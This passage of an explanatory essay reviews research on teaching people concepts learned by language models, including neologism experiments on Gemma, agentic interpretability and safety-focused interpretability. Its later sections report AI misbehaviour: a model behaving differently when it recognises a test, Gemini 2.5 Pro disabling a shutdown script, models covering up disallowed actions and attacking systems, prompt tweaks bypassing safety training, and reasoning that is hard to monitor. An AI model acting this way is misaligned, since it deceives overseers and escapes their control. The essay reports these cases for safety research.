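| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model than Gemma, wrote each long description by condensing Gemma's answers to the questionnaire into one instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini's description of the word that made Gemma say "like" all the time came partly from seeing the habit in Gemma's answers. The same could have happened with the word for flattery, since Gemma's answers about it were full of compliments. The 83% therefore measures what a strong model can work out from both Gemma's explanations and its behaviour.

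Plug-in evaluation also measures how well a description controls the model's output, which is not quite the same as how well it captures a word's meaning. The word for wrong answers was learned from responses with factual errors. Gemini's summary of it calls for single random words, strings of characters and no complete sentences. This describes factual error poorly, but it scored 127% because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer. Gemma's synonyms for the long-answer word included "detailed" and "lengthy", which are about right but scored only −6% and 13%.

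The researchers started each new word with a copy of an existing word's embedding, and many of the other synonyms seem to come from that existing word. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for saying "like" began as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". The low average for synonyms may be partly due to these starting words.

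In an earlier, informal experiment, Gemma had learned a new word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for ten synonyms, its reply described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" second. The researchers thought this was a failure until they tested it. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and its tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The request also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had not been trained on the new word. Its median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that look unrelated to people but have a similar effect on models.

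In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post on both papers, Hewitt says that directly asking Gemma for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" describes the learned word better than the researchers' own phrase does. But "terse" is also an ordinary English word, and Hewitt doesn't say in the post what happens when someone asks for a terse answer.

It is also unclear whether "lack" has a hidden meaning for machines. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also give a short one, but nobody seems to have tested this. Asking for "a text answer" worked almost as well, with an average of 17.7 sentences, so some of the effect may come from the odd phrasing. The phrasing can't explain all of it, because "a record answer" changed nothing. Comparing "lack" with a few dozen random words would help show how much it does explain.

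### Would ordinary words have done as well?

The result of 83% against 92% supports the objection that existing words suffice. For most of these concepts, a paragraph of English controlled Gemma about as well as the new word did. This is not very surprising, since every concept began as an English instruction. The paper's test on five more specific topics, such as references to islands, also supports this objection. Gemma wrote the training responses for that test from an English description of each topic, and the new word then scored about the same as the description, slightly higher on three topics and lower on two.

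A single English word might still carry the concept, despite the 25% for synonyms. Gemma came up with those synonyms, so they may not be the best words in the language, and the researchers didn't test an obvious choice such as "concise" in the same way.

Other groups have compared new words with plain instructions more directly. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words on another small model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and an English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a word only on definitions of "hallucinations", the false statements that models make up. Telling the model not to hallucinate cut false answers from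 28.7% to 21.9% when the instruction used the new word, and to 19.1% when it used the ordinary one. Both drops came mostly from the model declining to answer more often.

New words do better when a prompt has to do several things at once, as one would expect from the position paper's reply. Sastre and Rosá also taught their model a technique from language teaching, in which the teacher repeats a pupil's sentence in corrected form. The model asked a follow-up question more reliably with a new word for the technique than with all the definitions in its prompt. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained separate tokens for behaviours such as answering in French or within 50 words, and another token that means "and". Single tokens worked about as well as instructions, and combinations of tokens worked better than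 instructions. Using tokens and instructions together worked best.

New words don't automatically work together. When Park and colleagues used both of their words in one prompt, the score for child-friendly answers fell to 23.4%. In the follow-up paper, prompts with two new words averaged 52%, and training the words on more varied phrasings raised the average to 76%.

Some evidence also suggests that a word can help a model more than a description can. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, gave several models three examples of XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ. Adding the name "XOR" helped much more than adding an explanation of the rule. Neither the name nor an explanation helped with XNOR, the opposite operation, whose name is about 15 times rarer in print. A word presumably has to appear often in a model's training data before it helps more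 than its definition. Berthon and colleagues then trained new words for two unfamiliar operations separately, and the model could use them together without further training.

Stronger models may not need a trained embedding for human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues also tried introducing a made-up word in the prompt, with ten examples of its use. On five of the simple concepts, Gemma closed 46% of the gap this way and Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96%. If this holds more generally, people will be able to teach models new words much as they teach each other, and learning words from the models will be the harder problem.

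### Have people learned a machine's concept from a new word?

Neither paper tests whether volunteers can learn one of the new words and apply it to examples they haven't seen, though the grandmaster study had people solve new puzzles after their lessons. The researchers did learn a few things about Gemma, such as its response to "lack". These facts about the model's behavior are useful for controlling it. Kim also hopes to learn what a model knows about the world, but the concepts in these experiments revealed little of that.

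The follow-up paper calls the concept closest to M−H "likely". An answer is likely if Gemini gives it a clearly higher average probability than it gives a reference answer to the same question. People can understand this definition, but they would struggle to tell by reading which of two answers meets it. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for "likely" on Gemma, together with words for "short" and "numerical" (containing more numbers). Asking for a likely answer worked 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt.

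Much of the new word's effect seems to come from brevity. Asking only for a short answer produced a likely one 72% of the time, more often than asking for a likely one did. Hewitt and colleagues reply that Gemma can't simply be shortening its answers, because only 4% were short when they asked for answers that were both numerical and likely. Of those answers, 24% were likely, compared with 10% when they asked only for numerical ones. The word therefore appears to convey something besides length, but the effect is modest. The paper includes Gemma's explanations of the seven simple words but not of this one, though an explanation of it could have told people something they didn't know.

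Reading a model's internal state directly in ordinary words has a related limit. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) describe a method that proposes phrases that might match a model's activations and scores how well each one fits. It can detect, for example, that a model represents "black hole" before it answers "event horizon". Across five models, the right phrase reached the top ten for 23% to 62% of prompts. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, this rose to between 80% and 99%. Most failures therefore occurred because the method hadn't proposed the right phrase, and for a concept in M−H there may be no phrase to propose. Gong and colleagues also warn that when a model describes its own activations freely, familiar word associations can override what the activations contain. Self-verbalization may well have the same weakness.

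This leaves Kim's proposal with a difficulty. People don't strictly need a new word if the model can explain it in English, though it may save them time, and without an explanation they only have a name for something they don't understand. Hewitt and colleagues accept that naming a concept doesn't make anyone understand it, and say a good new word should refer to something just beyond what the learner already knows. In a blog post, Hewitt adds that nobody knows when self-verbalization works, and asks whether it is less likely to work for concepts less closely tied to particular words. Many of the concepts Kim most wants to learn are probably of that kind.

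Kim's example of *jeong* suggests a solution, because people learn that word from a long explanation and many examples, which they can understand using concepts they already have. Researchers could try teaching "likely" the same way. They could show everyone pairs of answers, give only some people Gemma's explanation of the word, and compare how well the two groups pick the more "likely" answer in new pairs of equal length.

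## Does this aim serve safety or compete with it?

Kim doesn't think researchers have to choose between learning from machines and making them safe. In her December 2023 workshop talk, Kim argued that alignment depends on learning from M−H. Her argument has three steps:

1. When a machine behaves in a way that nobody was prepared for, the behaviour probably comes from M−H.
2. People can't align a machine with a value if one side has no concept for it. The machine may lack a concept for something people value, or it may represent something people would care about but can't yet understand.
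3. People should therefore expand H. This would prepare them for unexpected harm and help them build machines that communicate better.

If M and H were the same, people would still have to decide which values a machine should have and find a technical way to instil them. Kim didn't say that alignment would be easy in that case.

Some surprising behaviour has turned out to involve only familiar concepts. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared, at a rate of roughly 8% according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,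 a post by Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind.

Everyone involved already knew what a test was, but they hadn't known how much the model's recognition of tests was affecting its behaviour. Kim's circles show which concepts people and machines have, but a machine can also use a shared concept when people don't expect it to. Nanda's team found an even simpler explanation for why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning showed that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, it always allowed the shutdown.

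These cases don't refute Kim, because people find it easiest to notice and explain misbehaviour they already have concepts for. Hewitt and colleagues point to a better candidate for M−H. Changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and sometimes bypasses the model's safety training, but people can't yet explain why the change has this effect.

The step about values covers two problems that need different solutions. If a machine lacks a human concept, people have to teach it to the machine, which expands M. Learning from M−H helps only when the machine has a concept that people lack. Developers also convey values without first agreeing on a vocabulary, by rating a model's answers and training it to produce more like the ones they prefer. Hewitt and colleagues ask why safety teams would still rely on better data for this training if researchers had found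 high-level concepts of safety inside models. Ratings can't guarantee that a model learns the intended value, though, because it may learn a different one that fits all the rated examples. Kim's worry about mismatched concepts applies there.

There is little evidence yet that expanding human knowledge leads to better machines. The chess study changed how grandmasters played but did not change AlphaZero. The discovery that Gemma gives refusals low ratings is closer to such evidence, since a developer could use it to correct the ratings, but the discovery required no new concept.

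New concepts could also mislead people. An audience member at the workshop pointed out that people constantly misuse p-values, and asked how to keep people from reducing a new vocabulary to simpler ideas. Kim said she had no answer, and that researchers should study people as much as they study machines. A half-understood concept could be worse for safety than none if it leads people to trust a system they should be checking.

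### Could people restrict machines, or wait for them to converge?

Another audience member asked Kim why she didn't focus on restricting M instead of expanding H. She took this as a question about whether people should learn all of M, so she didn't address restricting it. She replied that M is too big and that parts of it may be beyond current human intelligence.

If unexpected harm comes from M−H, developers could try to keep M−H small, for example by limiting how far a system's abilities exceed those of people. They could also avoid using a system for decisions that nobody can follow. Kim could reply that this would mean giving up much of what she hopes people will learn in medicine and science. But she accepts that M will never equal H, so some of the risk will remain however much people learn. This makes restriction more attractive where mistakes would do serious harm.

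If researchers choose which parts of M to learn, as Kim proposes, they would have to identify dangerous concepts before understanding them. They could start from a worrying behaviour and look for the concepts behind it. Kim suggested trying one such behaviour, hallucination, after chess.

Others expect the gap to close as models get larger, a view Hewitt and colleagues call automatic convergence. In a few years, language models went from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry and code, so the overlap between M and H has clearly grown. If the trend continues, the differences might disappear. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap could seem to narrow while machines were approaching human performance, but that systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are likely to widen it as they surpass people.

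Both sides may be right about different parts of the gap between what machines know and what people know. Larger models seem to pick up human concepts more easily, as Gemini did when it learned made-up words from ten examples, but growth can also add to what machines know and people don't. However, a machine can outperform people without having any concept they lack. For example, someone who can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head still understands what a calculator does.

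Physicists may face the problem Kim describes. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a book excerpt in MIT Technology Review, reports that Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science", but thinks tools, possibly AI themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. According to the same summary, Kim currently aims to transfer at least some of a network's knowledge to people. That would be valuable for physics even if it did nothing for safety.

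### Learning through conversation

Kim's most detailed proposal for such a tool is to have the model act as a teacher. Kim, Hewitt, Nanda and colleagues (2025) call this agentic interpretability in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, and contrast it with inspective interpretability, in which researchers examine a model's internals without its help.

An agentic method has three components. The model takes the initiative, for example by clarifying something the user hasn't asked about. The model and the user talk over several turns. They also build mental models of each other. The model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and the user gets better at understanding the model. Without a mental model of the user, the model would have to guess what to explain, and would probably explain too much.

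In the paper's imaginary chess example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model talks with a player and works out that she understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a concept called super_chess_37, designs puzzles around it and explains the idea a little at a time, while she asks questions. The tutor is looking for what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, the tasks a learner can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. The grandmasters in the real study had to work out AlphaZero's ideas from its moves and couldn't ask questions.

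Interpretability researchers usually want explanations as a means to something else, such as fixing a fault. Kim and colleagues also value human understanding for its own sake. They worry that people, especially those without technical training, will otherwise fall behind as models improve. Human understanding is a reasonable goal, but it makes agentic interpretability hard to compare with safety work, because a project could achieve it without making any system safer.

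Success is also hard to measure. The user's replies shape the conversation, so each person gets a slightly different lesson, and small changes in wording may change the model's responses. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Their best answer is to test whether the user can apply the concept to new examples. Suppose a concept assigns the value $c = f(x, y)$ to an input $x$ and an output $y$. After the conversation, the user sees new examples and estimates their values, and researchers compare each estimate $\hat{c}$ with $c$. For instance, someone who has learned that a model rates flowery language highly should be able to predict which new answers will get high ratings. When nobody can compute $f$, researchers can measure performance on a task instead, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up.

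The prediction test matters because models have little insight into why they behave as they do, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They compare models to native speakers, who use grammar fluently but struggle to teach its rules. A model could therefore give a clear, convincing and false account of itself, and a user who believed it would make poor predictions on new examples.

Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human users while researchers develop a method, to save money. This could make a method look better than it is, because one model may pick up another's concepts more easily than a person would. For example, the word "lack" made Gemini's answers much shorter even though Gemini had never been trained on the concept behind it.

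### What if the model doesn't cooperate?

A deceptive model could use its knowledge of what a user misunderstands to mislead them. Kim and colleagues accept that agentic interpretability depends on a cooperative model and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. They say inspective methods may be better for high-stakes safety work, such as checking a model for hidden goals. This position is much more modest than Kim's 2023 suggestion that expanding human knowledge might be the only way to do interpretability.

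They do offer one way to question a model that may be deceptive, called "open-model surgery". Researchers would talk with the model while changing its internals, for example by cutting a connection or amplifying an activation, and ask it to explain what changed. Surgeons similarly talk with awake patients during brain surgery to find out what each area does. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see happening inside it, which should make lying harder.

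The idea is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The researchers could catch a lie only if they understood the model's internals well enough to recognise a contradiction, so this approach needs good inspective methods too. An honest model with little insight into itself would also contradict the evidence, so researchers would need a way to tell its mistakes from lies.

Kim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted people to use this period to catch up. That period may be ending, since Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the recent behaviour of Claude and other AI systems. Models may still be honest in most conversations, but a safety case can't depend on their being honest in all of them.

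### Reading the whole network

Complete reverse engineering would avoid this dependence on the model's honesty. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. If it worked, researchers could explain current safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in future models. Because they wouldn't need to guess which concepts to look for, they could find parts of M−H as well as deception. Kim said in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability might provide insights that bring people and machines closer to communicating.

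Hewitt and colleagues doubt that a complete map of a network would be enough. They argue that mapping doesn't scale well as models gain components, and they point out that biologists have mapped all the neural connections of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't meaningfully understand how its nervous system works. The right level of detail for a map isn't obvious, and a person may not be ready to learn its parts.

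Recent work has weakened the argument about scale. Researchers had long thought that many neurons were unreadable because they respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues that researchers misread much of this evidence. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the units he counts have one main job and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. One neuron responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also found that neurons have short descriptions and predictable activity. One of its co-authors is Thomas McGrath, who led the first AlphaZero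 study.

According to an October entry in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are less contradictory than they look, because someone can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. The worm example shows the same gap.

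Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even if every part of a network were perfectly readable, some connections between the parts would probably be irrelevant or harmful side effects of squeezing many signals through a limited space. These connections can look like part of the computation. The study used a single-layer model, which suggests researchers are still far from reading a large model like a program.

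Most of the neurons Cammarata describes stand for things people already have words for. If he is right, either M−H is smaller than Kim thinks, or it lies mainly in how neurons work together. Schut and colleagues' work on chess suggests the second, since they found that AlphaZero's new concepts often combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In that case, a nearly complete list of neuron descriptions could still leave out what Kim most wants to learn.

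### Putting safety first

Nanda helped write the 2021 case for reverse engineering, but his team has since given up on it as its main goal. In the December 2025 talk, he pointed out that the attempt to understand whole networks had contributed nothing to the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where subtracting a single difference in activations had been enough.

His team now starts by asking what it would take for artificial general intelligence to turn out well. The team picks an intermediate goal, such as stopping future models from noticing that they are being tested, and then looks for a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem in current models. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they check whether it has produced something that helps with a concrete task.

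Nanda came to this view partly because he was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into simpler components that researchers hope to interpret. His team spent the first half of 2024 improving technical scores without learning much about whether the method was useful. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't thought of, but simpler methods beat them when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

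Kim drew much the same lesson from saliency maps. In 2023 she told researchers to ask what question their method was meant to answer, and Nanda's team thanks her as one of the people who made its points earlier. The chess study also fits Nanda's format quite well, since its quiz is a measurable task. Kim and Nanda differ over what to aim for. By Nanda's standard, teaching a grandmaster a new idea is worthwhile only if it leads to safer AI, perhaps by showing how to extract unfamiliar concepts from models that matter more.

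The Claude example also supports Kim's earlier work more than her later aim. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations by contrasting prompts about a concept they already had, much as TCAV does with pictures. The later methods, which look for concepts nobody has named, have no comparable safety result. But Nanda's experience with sparse autoencoders suggests that looking for the unexpected can be useful when researchers don't know why a model is misbehaving.

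Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. It used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey says it now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that Anthropic increasingly needs to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real people and systems. In these investigations, the main question is often what the model was "thinking" at the time.

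Another reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. The same trend is a problem for agentic interpretability, because a conversation reveals less about a model that does more of its thinking silently.

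It may also give Kim her best argument on safety. A monitor that reads activations can only warn people about things they know to look for or can recognise once the monitor describes them. If a model acted on a harmful concept in M−H, the monitor could miss it or report a familiar concept that only roughly matched. Teaching people such concepts in advance could help them build better monitors. But the incidents Lindsey describes, such as cyberattacks and cover-ups, involve behaviour people already understand, and catching those is more urgent for a safety team with limited time.
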